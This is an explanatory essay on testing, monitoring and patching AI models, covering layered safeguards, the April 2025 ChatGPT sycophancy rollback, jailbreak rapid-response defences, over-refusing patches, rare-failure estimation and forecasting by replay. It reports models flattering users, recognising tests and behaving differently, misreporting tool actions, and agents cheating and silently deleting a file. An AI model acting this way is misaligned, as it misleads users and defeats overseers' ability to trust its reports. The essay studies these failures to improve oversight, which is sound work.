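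That estimate assumes that every report is correct, and many are not. Of the 5,087 reports, Anthropic sent 3,225 to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, published the results for 34 of Anthropic's reports. Of the 25 he had judged, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. False reports take up maintainers' time, and the curl project now accepts reports of low and medium severity only in public, which removes the private stage for those flaws.

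Anthropic says human checking limits how fast it can report software flaws. An AI developer could face the same problem with failures of its own model. If automated monitors flag possible failures faster than staff can investigate them, it may take weeks for someone who can act on a crucial report to read it, so detection remains slow.

### The arithmetic of layers

Some flaws will always go unpatched, so security engineers assume any single safeguard will sometimes fail and put others behind it. A company might filter incoming email, block unknown programs from running and watch its network for unusual traffic.

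Suppose three safeguards each miss 5 percent of attacks. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125 percent, which is 125 attacks in a million. Now suppose one attack in a hundred uses a weakness common to all three, for example because they rely on the same faulty list of trusted programs. Those attacks all get through, and the total rises to about 1 percent, or 10,000 in a million. Each safeguard still misses 5 percent, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

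| Safeguards | Attacks that get through if failures are independent | Attacks that get through if 1% of attacks defeat every safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 1.0% |

When safeguards share a weakness, the third adds little and the fourth adds almost nothing. A developer would do better to replace one of them with one that works differently, even if it misses 10 percent of attacks. If the replacement does not share the weakness, it stops nine in ten of the attacks that defeat the others, and the share of attacks that get past all the safeguards falls to about 0.1 percent.

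Even the 1 percent figure is an average over attacks. An attacker who discovers the shared weakness will use it every time, and those attacks will succeed until somebody notices.

### Barak's case for detection

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who was also working at OpenAI, argued in January 2025 that AI safety should follow computer security, and he doubts that it can follow aviation. Barak (2025) points out in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that commercial flying now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but deaths per kilometre took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold. He expects AI to develop far too quickly for such gradual improvement. General-purpose AI also lacks a simple measure of success like aviation's safe landing.

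Barak wants AI to have several layers of defence, built in during training, in use and in monitoring, and does not expect a single brilliant idea to make it safe. He wants developers to start building these layers now because good practice spreads slowly. His example is MD5, a method of checking that nobody has altered a file. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. He also notes that better ways of finding software flaws would be little use if companies could not securely send patches to users' machines.

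His most distinctive claim is that detection matters more than prevention. He quotes a former colleague, Butler Lampson, who used to say that an alarm protects a house from burglars better than a lock does. Much AI safety work trains models to refuse harmful requests. But someone determined to build a biological weapon will not give up after a refusal, and may turn to published information or other people for help. Many questions are also ambiguous. If 90 percent of the people who ask a particular biology question have good reasons and 10 percent do not, a model given only the question must either refuse the 90 percent or help the 10 percent. An investigator who can see who is asking and what else they have asked may be able to tell the two groups apart.

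Barak adds that monitoring turns the odds against the attacker, who needs only one success to get past refusals but must escape detection on every attempt to get past a monitor. Suppose that a model refuses 99 percent of an attacker's requests and that each attempt is independent. The attacker then has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one answer within 300 attempts. A monitor that flags only 1 percent of requests has the same chance of catching the attacker at least once in those 300 attempts. If it flags 10 percent, it has about a 92 percent chance of catching the attacker no later than the first answer.

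This is a good argument for monitoring, but it assumes that the attacker needs many attempts, that the attacker can't find a blind spot in the monitor, and that somebody acts on the flag in time. The argument is strongest for long projects such as building a weapon, where one answer is rarely enough, and much weaker for an AI agent that deletes an archive in a single step.

Barak says that developers can flag conversations on slight suspicion, because a false alarm does the user no harm and only takes up investigators' time. That time depends heavily on the threshold for flagging. At a billion conversations a day, a monitor that wrongly flags one in 100,000 produces 10,000 false alarms. If each takes ten minutes to dismiss, about 200 people working full time could handle them. If the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, the company would need about 20,000 people. Barak also acknowledges that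 monitoring conflicts with privacy and could make it easier for governments to watch their citizens.

For high-stakes uses, he still wants developers to be able to make a model follow its rules with as many "nines" of reliability as the task needs, though he says nobody knows how to do this yet.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A good software patch covers inputs nobody has thought of. The standard remedy for a flaw like Ghost's is to make the database treat whatever a visitor sends as data, never as a command. This fix applies to every request that passes through the repaired code, however an attacker words it.

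Programmers do not always fix the underlying cause of a flaw. *Security Mindset*, an essay by someone who has worked in computer security since 2000, describes a client whose website let attackers plant code that would run in other people's browsers. Every year the author reported the same flaw in the same web form, the client added a more complicated filter to block the latest example, and the author got past it with a new one. The proper fix was to display anything a user typed as plain text.

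Repairs to an AI model tend to resemble the client's filters. The model has no single faulty line to correct, so developers work from examples of the failure, and the fix may not carry over to a request that means the same thing in different words. The next section describes experiments on this. Bloomfield and Rushby's guards are closer to a proper remedy, at least for actions.

Programmers do not always use the remedies they know. Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat* attributes about 10,000 of the 48,196 flaws recorded in 2025 to three types that the industry has understood for decades, including the types found in Ghost and on the client's website.

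A single flaw is also harder to define in a model than in ordinary software. Two researchers who find the Ghost flaw can point to the same code and share an identifier. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in answer to two different questions, nobody may know whether the answers have a common cause, or whether fixing one will correct the other. The chatbot may also answer the same question differently each time, which makes a report harder to confirm.

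Many AI failures involve no attacker. When a chatbot gets tax calculations wrong for ordinary users, its error rate matters a great deal, and the reasons for ignoring failure rates in software security do not apply. A misaligned model is closer to the security case, because it might misbehave only in particular situations.

*Security Mindset* raises the more basic problem that developers may not get several real examples of a catastrophic AI failure to learn from. The software industry needed many real attacks of the same kind before it understood the right remedy for code planted in web pages, and it was able to keep learning because companies generally survived the attacks.

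## Repairing a chatbot: the ChatGPT update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of the model behind ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The company found that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

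OpenAI explained the update twice, briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In *2nd May 2025*, the software engineer Willison (2025) called the first account thin but compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports much of what OpenAI left out.

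### How flattery passed the tests

The model was GPT-4o, the default in ChatGPT. OpenAI updates it by training it further. The model answers a prompt, and several "reward signals" score the answer, for example on whether it is correct, safe and likely to please the user. The training makes high-scoring answers more common.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the signal seemed useful, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Testing changes one at a time cannot show how they interact, and ten changes can combine in more than 1,000 ways.

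OpenAI's automated tests of the finished update generally looked good. The company then ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

Some expert testers had doubts. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines discouraged it and its competitor Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI gave its good metrics more weight than a few people's negative impressions and released the update.

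The trial matched the pattern of use about as well as any test could, because real users were asking their own questions. But it lacked a definition of failure, which Pan and colleagues list among the requirements for any reliability claim. Flattery raises both approval and return visits, so it registered as an improvement. Even a hundred times as many users would have made those measurements more precise without exposing the fault.

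The training and the trial also shared the weakness of treating users' approval as a sign of quality. This was a common-cause failure, in which the mistake that produced the fault also kept one of the main checks from detecting it. The expert testers, who judged the answers for themselves, were the ones who noticed the fault. Boeing's test pilot had likewise found the danger in MCAS before release, and both companies released their products anyway.

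### Five days from release to rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users complained right away. The company watched their reactions for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, and the rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

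Detection took about three days and the full repair about two more. Several conditions made this speed possible. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so many of them would encounter a common fault within hours, and anyone could recognise an absurd compliment. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, so a single change reached everyone, and it had an earlier version to restore. The harm to most users was also slight.

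Most of the changes OpenAI then promised concern checks before release. It said it would test for sycophancy, let behavioural problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, and give expert testers' impressions more weight even when test results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. The company accepts that its tests will never catch everything and that real use will reveal some subtle problems first. A release test can then help stop those problems from coming back in the next model.

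These promises depend on managers being willing to delay a popular update. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that users were not connecting with the newer, safer model. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

### What the rollback left in place

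The version OpenAI restored dated from late March, and it was also too flattering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic and annoying. But the March version was better at mathematics, science and coding than the one before it, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going back further. In ordinary software, programmers can often reverse one faulty change and keep the rest, but returning to an older model means giving up everything the newer one learned.

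Warnings had also come in March, when Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The most obvious flattery lasted five days, but a milder form continued for more than four months, until OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default in August. Its replacement, GPT-5, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

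Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The timing of the crises does not prove that ChatGPT caused them.

Some of the harm came before the April update. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, almost two weeks before the update. His parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. After the parents sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

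By December 2026, a San Francisco judge was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and that, when he expressed suicidal thoughts, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. If the court finds this true, a severe form of the failure remained after a year of repairs.

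Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it claimed its harmful products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite sycophancy as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI replied that it has strong protections for young people and that "no system can be perfect" (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment on the California cases until the facts emerge in court.

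### Distress among hundreds of millions of users

OpenAI's figures suggest that many vulnerable people use ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first group would include about 560,000 people and the other two about 1.2 million each, with some overlap.

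Many of the people counted in these figures would have been in distress without ChatGPT, so the figures do not measure harm. But even rare bad answers could reach many people. If ChatGPT responded badly to one in 100 of the people who showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be 12,000 people a week.

Such failures are much harder to detect than flattery about a cafe, because a person whose delusion the chatbot confirms is unlikely to press thumbs-down. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence operations, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Searching is also difficult, because only about one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector caught every such message and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others, then in 10 million messages it would flag about 1,000 correctly and raise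 about 10,000 false alarms.

OpenAI read ChatGPT's usage figures as a sign of success, though they could have been a warning. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use it more, but a rise in daily visits was still weak evidence that the April update was good for people.

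On 3 October 2025, OpenAI deployed another update for users in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI estimates that answers falling short of its standards became 65 to 80 percent less common than with the August version of GPT-5. Mental health clinicians compared the new version with GPT-4o on more than 1,800 answers in difficult conversations and found that the new version gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers, depending on the subject.

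The automated tests showed a bigger improvement. In hard conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27 percent with the August version to 92 percent, which means unacceptable answers fell by about 89 percent. Clinicians found that unacceptable answers on the same subject fell by 39 percent compared with GPT-4o. The two comparisons used different earlier models and probably different conversations. OpenAI also used the same written definitions of a good answer to train the model and to track its progress, so the automated score may be too generous. The clinicians' ratings are also imprecise, since they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

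This is real progress, and OpenAI has added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. But in the hardest conversations, around half of the undesirable answers remained. The company has since worked on detecting dangers that become clear only gradually over many messages, and it calls this a difficult, long-term challenge. Later improvements cannot help someone who has already died. Releasing the model first and fixing it later worked far less well for these users than for people who were merely annoyed.

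### Does a patch cover more than the examples?

A rollback works only if an earlier version does not have the fault. Otherwise the developer has to patch the model and hope that the patch fixes more than the reported examples.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested quick repair on jailbreaks, requests designed to get past a model's safeguards. They argued that developers had failed to build defences that resist every jailbreak, and that repairing them quickly might be a better aim. They gave each defence as few as one successful example of each of six known types of jailbreak. Another language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar examples per type for the defence to learn from.

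The best of their five defences retrained a filter, a separate model that screens requests before the main model answers them. With one real example of each type of attack, it cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6 percent, averaged over three models, and that of variants it had not seen by 93.6 percent. The filter blocked only slightly more ordinary requests than before. Across both groups, 1.3 percent of attacks succeeded with the generated examples, compared with about 12 percent without them.

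The difference between a 99.6 and a 93.6 percent reduction in successful attacks matters when an attacker keeps trying. Suppose that half of all attempts succeeded before the patch and that attempts are independent. For a 90 percent chance of at least one success, an attacker would need about 1,150 attempts after a 99.6 percent reduction, but only about 70 after a 93.6 percent reduction.

Another defence blocked requests that matched certain patterns of text. It also did very well against similar attacks but much worse against variants, like the website filters in *Security Mindset* that a tester got past every year. Even the variants belonged to types of attack the defences had already been exposed to, so the experiment is a poor guide to how well a patch would work against an entirely new type.

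More recently, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise methods and data for further training to reduce ten kinds of failure in a model's behaviour, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods reduced all ten significantly and largely preserved the model's general ability. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had not trained against, to multi-turn conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

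This suggests that training can correct a tendency as well as particular answers. But the agents worked on failures that public tests could already measure. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so it would have had to build one before using such a method.

### When a patch blocks too much

A patch can stop a failure by making the model refuse too much. To see how often this happens, *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) collected harmful requests that eight openly available models had answered, and applied four repair methods to four of those models. The methods make a model refuse by adjusting its internal activity as it runs, without changing its weights.

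For each harmful request, they tested 19 rewordings and ten harmless look-alikes, which shared either its structure or its alarming words. A question about the history of chemical weapons, for example, may share several words with a request to make one. A good patch should refuse the rewordings and still answer the look-alikes. These are the results for Llama 8B, one of the four models:

| Repair method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless look-alikes answered | Score on a general knowledge test |
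|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |

With CAST, the general knowledge score barely changed, but the model now refused more than a quarter of the harmless look-alikes. A developer who checked only the general score would have thought the patch had no side effects.

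Results varied widely between models. With AlphaSteer, a small Qwen model refused 92.5 percent of the harmful requests and still answered 94.2 percent of the look-alikes, but its general score fell by almost five points. With AST, a small Gemma model answered only 28.4 percent of the look-alikes. All four models were small, and repairs by retraining may behave differently, so the exact percentages probably do not apply to ChatGPT.

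The findings of Canesse and colleagues cast doubt on how developers often judge a patch. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a patch, in the form of a prefix, that cut one Llama model's rate of toxic output from 92.5 to 18.3 percent on prompts chosen to provoke it. The model's general knowledge score fell by only 0.6 points, but a general score cannot rule out the kind of damage that Canesse and colleagues found.

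A developer should therefore test each patch on new wordings of the failure and on harmless requests that resemble it, and keep those tests for later versions. With 30 requests per repaired failure, as in *PatchBench*, a thousand repairs would need 30,000 test requests, which a computer can run easily if another model can grade the answers. The grading model in *PatchBench* agreed with the majority of human graders 92.6 percent of the time. Researchers still don't know how a large number of patches would interfere with one another.

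Peng and colleagues do not recommend relying on quick repair alone when a single answer could directly cause substantial harm. They expect quick repair to work better when an attacker needs a long exchange with the model, or when people try a new jailbreak on something minor, such as making the model swear, before anyone uses it for something dangerous. The developer then gets an early warning, but still has to act on it. OpenAI's leaders had the strange emails in March 2025, but a month later the company released a version that flattered people even more.

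## Estimating a language model's rare failures before release

Suppose a developer wants to be 95 percent confident that a chatbot fails in some particular way in fewer than one conversation in a million. By the formula for failure-free testing, the developer needs about 3 million test conversations without a failure. A chatbot that holds a billion conversations a day holds that many in just over four minutes. At one cent per conversation, the test would cost $30,000. A test of 4.7 million conversations with one failure would support the same claim.

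The cost of testing rises in proportion to the rarity of the failure. At the same price per test, ruling out a rate of one in a billion would cost $30 million, and one in a trillion $30 billion. Direct testing is therefore hopeless for a catastrophe that happens once in a trillion conversations, though at one in a million the number of tests is not the main obstacle.

### Why 3 million clean tests may prove little

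The calculation assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones. Suppose that 1 percent of real conversations include an uploaded file, that none of the test conversations do, and that the chatbot fails in one in 1,000 conversations with a file. The real failure rate is then at least ten in a million, but more tests without files would never detect these failures.

A chatbot can answer the same request differently each time, so tests also need to repeat each request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models that developers had trained to refuse them. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when it answered each request 10,000 times. For Phi-4, the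 figure rose from 1 to 27 percent. Innocent rewordings of a request could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a good test needs many different requests as well as many answers to each.

Nobody can read 3 million conversations, so developers usually have another model grade them. If the grader misses half of all failures at random, the developer needs twice as many clean tests. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal it. The UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to measure how often AI agents cheated in its tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may have missed some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar warning about its own figures on cheating.

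A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI researchers (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*) gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model labelled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each traditional test and 5.4 percent of those from real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question.

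Those figures show that GPT-5.2 can identify a test when asked. To see how often it does so unprompted, the researchers searched the reasoning it writes before answering. They found mentions of being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples from misalignment tests and in 0.018 percent of real conversations. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass 3 million tests that it recognises, however often it fails in real use.

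### Forecasting from requests that have not failed yet

Even a perfectly representative test of n conversations will probably miss failures much rarer than one in n. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from requests that had come close to producing one. The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the company's Claude models.

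The researchers first chose a behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a particular dangerous chemical. A language model then wrote 100,000 different requests designed to obtain those instructions. They did this for ten chemicals and nine biological topics.

The next step was to measure each request's "elicitation probability", the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour. Researchers can estimate this by collecting many answers and counting the bad ones. Another method needs less computation and uses the probabilities that a language model calculates for every possible next word. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a specific harmful sentence gives the probability of that sentence, even if the model never produces it. Two requests that the model has refused every time may therefore carry very different risks.

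Most of the danger comes from the few riskiest requests. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Among the riskiest requests, the share above a given score roughly follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log(share of requests above the score) = a × score + b

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to much larger numbers of requests. The justification is extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. The highest values drawn from many distributions settle into one of three patterns, and this line fits one of them, the Gumbel distribution.

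For example, suppose that the riskiest of 1,000 requests has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the tenth riskiest has one in 100 million. Between the tenth and the first, the number of zeros falls from eight to six, or by a quarter. If the line holds, it falls by another quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold:

| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the riskiest request | Basis |
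|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

A developer who collected one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly see no failure. But the forecast is that a million requests would include one that produces a failure about once in 340 attempts.

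The same line gives the chance of at least one failure among all the requests, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance that request i causes a failure. This can be high even when no single request is likely to cause one. If each of 500,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is more than 99 percent.

### How accurate the forecasts were

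Jones and colleagues checked forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 requests against results for 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts for dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent were. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was about fiftyfold, so the other 28 percent must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. But many of these probabilities were tiny, so even a large relative error could make little practical difference.

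Underestimates are worse for safety than overestimates. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The researchers also ran a smaller but more realistic experiment, collecting actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for a key word from the instructions. Their estimates were off by an average factor of only about 1.5.

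In a second set of experiments, on misalignment, the researchers gave a Claude model 100,000 sets of instructions, each describing a job and a personality, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability of a bad choice. When no instructions in the test had made a bad choice more likely than not, the forecasts were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. This is a small advantage in the case where a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does when it can act.

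The largest of these checks used 500,000 requests, while a popular chatbot receives billions of messages a day. Jones and colleagues think the line can be extended that far, but checking this directly would take billions of requests. They also assume that future requests will resemble the test requests, although attackers change their methods when old ones stop working. The method also depends on near misses. If a model misbehaved only when a request contained a secret password, ordinary requests might all score low and give no warning. Continually updating the forecast during real use, as the researchers suggest, would ease some of these problems.

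### Making failures common enough to measure

Researchers can also estimate how often a rare failure occurs by deliberately making it more common and then correcting for the change, a method called importance sampling. Suppose they alter a model so that 100 of its 1,000 answers to a request are harmful, and each harmful answer is 10,000 times more likely in the altered model than in the original. The original model's rate of harmful answers is then about 100 / 1,000 / 10,000, or one in 100,000. Sampling the original model directly would take about 100,000 answers to find one harmful answer.

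Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods on very small models by estimating the probability that a random input would make the model choose one particular word or word fragment. They first ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type to learn the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They then used each method to estimate these probabilities from about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling did best, which in this study meant favoring inputs that made the chosen word more likely.

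Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a curve to values inside the model and extending it to rare cases. This was less accurate, but it does not require finding an input that causes the failure. They compare the problem to estimating how often a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, gives a chosen output. That probability is easy to estimate, even though finding an input that gives the output is practically impossible.

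Such a method might eventually help with a model that behaves well only in tests. Researchers would define a range wide enough to include any input the model could receive in real use, and estimate the probability of a catastrophic action somewhere in that range. This is only an idea so far, because the experiments covered single words and models far smaller than a chatbot.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to full answers. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then corrected the results for that change. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing, so 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

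The estimate can be badly wrong if the distorted model fails in different ways from the original, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls "under-coverage". Suppose the original model gives one kind of harmful answer once in a million responses and another kind nine times in a million. If the distorted model almost never gives the second kind, the estimate will probably be near one in a million, when the true rate is ten in a million.

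*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If an event requires nine stages, and one case in ten passes each stage, its probability is one in a billion, but researchers only have to measure probabilities of one in ten. Like the other estimators, this method covers only the failure that the researchers have defined.

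### Replaying real conversations

Developers of popular chatbots can test a new model on real conversations, which are better for this than invented requests. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a newer model write the next answer. A grading model checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers later applied the same checks to the newer model's real conversations. They used about 1.3 million conversations in all.

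Their main forecast was for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. They completed it after the release but before looking at the results. These are five of the 20 rates, per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misreporting what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
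| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

(In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something.)

Across this forecast and two retrospective ones, most predictions came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction 92 percent of the time. OpenAI's older test, which used prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54 percent of the time.

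But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. All five forecasts that missed by more than a factor of two were too low. Encouragement of emotional reliance, one of the dangers OpenAI had promised to test for after the sycophancy episode, was forecast to fall slightly but rose to two and a half times its previous rate. A manager who trusted that forecast would have had no reason to delay the release.

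Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the replay and the real service, such as how the model's tools behaved. They calculate that without those differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Engineers can probably fix much of this mismatch. The dependence on past conversations is harder to fix, because people will use a model with new abilities in new ways. Replay also covers only one new answer at a time, so it is poorly suited to estimating harm that builds up over a long conversation. In early trials, however, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

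Replay greatly reduces the problem of models recognising tests, because the conversations are real up to the last answer. On all three measures, GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test in replay at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

Replaying conversations is still likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a one in ten chance of appearing in a replay of a million. The researchers also searched GPT-5.4's real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none, but they could rule out only those more common than about three in 100,000. At a billion conversations a day, a problem just below that rate would occur almost 30,000 times a day.

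Agents are harder to replay because they change files and send requests to other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had worked with the company's coding agent, Codex. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, a checking model misidentified the imitation as the real session 49.5 percent of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. This realism does not guarantee that the simulation will forecast rare accidents accurately.

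Outsiders do not have OpenAI's logs. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. Estimates with that error are accurate enough for an independent auditor to make a rough check of common failures.

### What current scores can predict

Published tests show that the best models still fail too often for some uses. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to answer correctly and consistently across repeated tries and variants.

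Repetition alone would produce most of that drop. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four questions in a row right 88.5 percent of the time and 20 in a row only 54 percent of the time. So an agent whose work depends on many steps can fail often even if it scores high on single questions, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes.

The scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising. Visual perception was involved in 73 percent of the wrong answers, so someone who works only with text should expect different results. The test is also too small to measure rare failures well, since even a perfect score on 544 independent questions would rule out only failure rates above about one in 180.

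Differences between models are much larger in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rates ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion.

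A gap that wide is very unlikely to be chance, and Gray Swan keeps its test tasks private to keep them out of training data. The ranking is therefore useful to a company choosing between agents. A high cheating rate may also be a sign of worse behaviour elsewhere. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such cheating matters more where the stakes are higher. That is plausible, but nobody can convert a cheating rate on storage tasks into a probability of catastrophe.

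The agent's rate of cheating on a company's own work may differ from 0.8 percent, because that work may offer more or fewer temptations than the 25 scenarios. The best agents may also have recognised some of the tests. Even if an agent completed 1,000 independent runs without cheating, its true rate could be as high as 0.3 percent, or 3,000 cases in a million tasks. One of those cases could be the deletion of a file that has no backup, so a company needs a safeguard against deletion even if it picks the agent with the best score.

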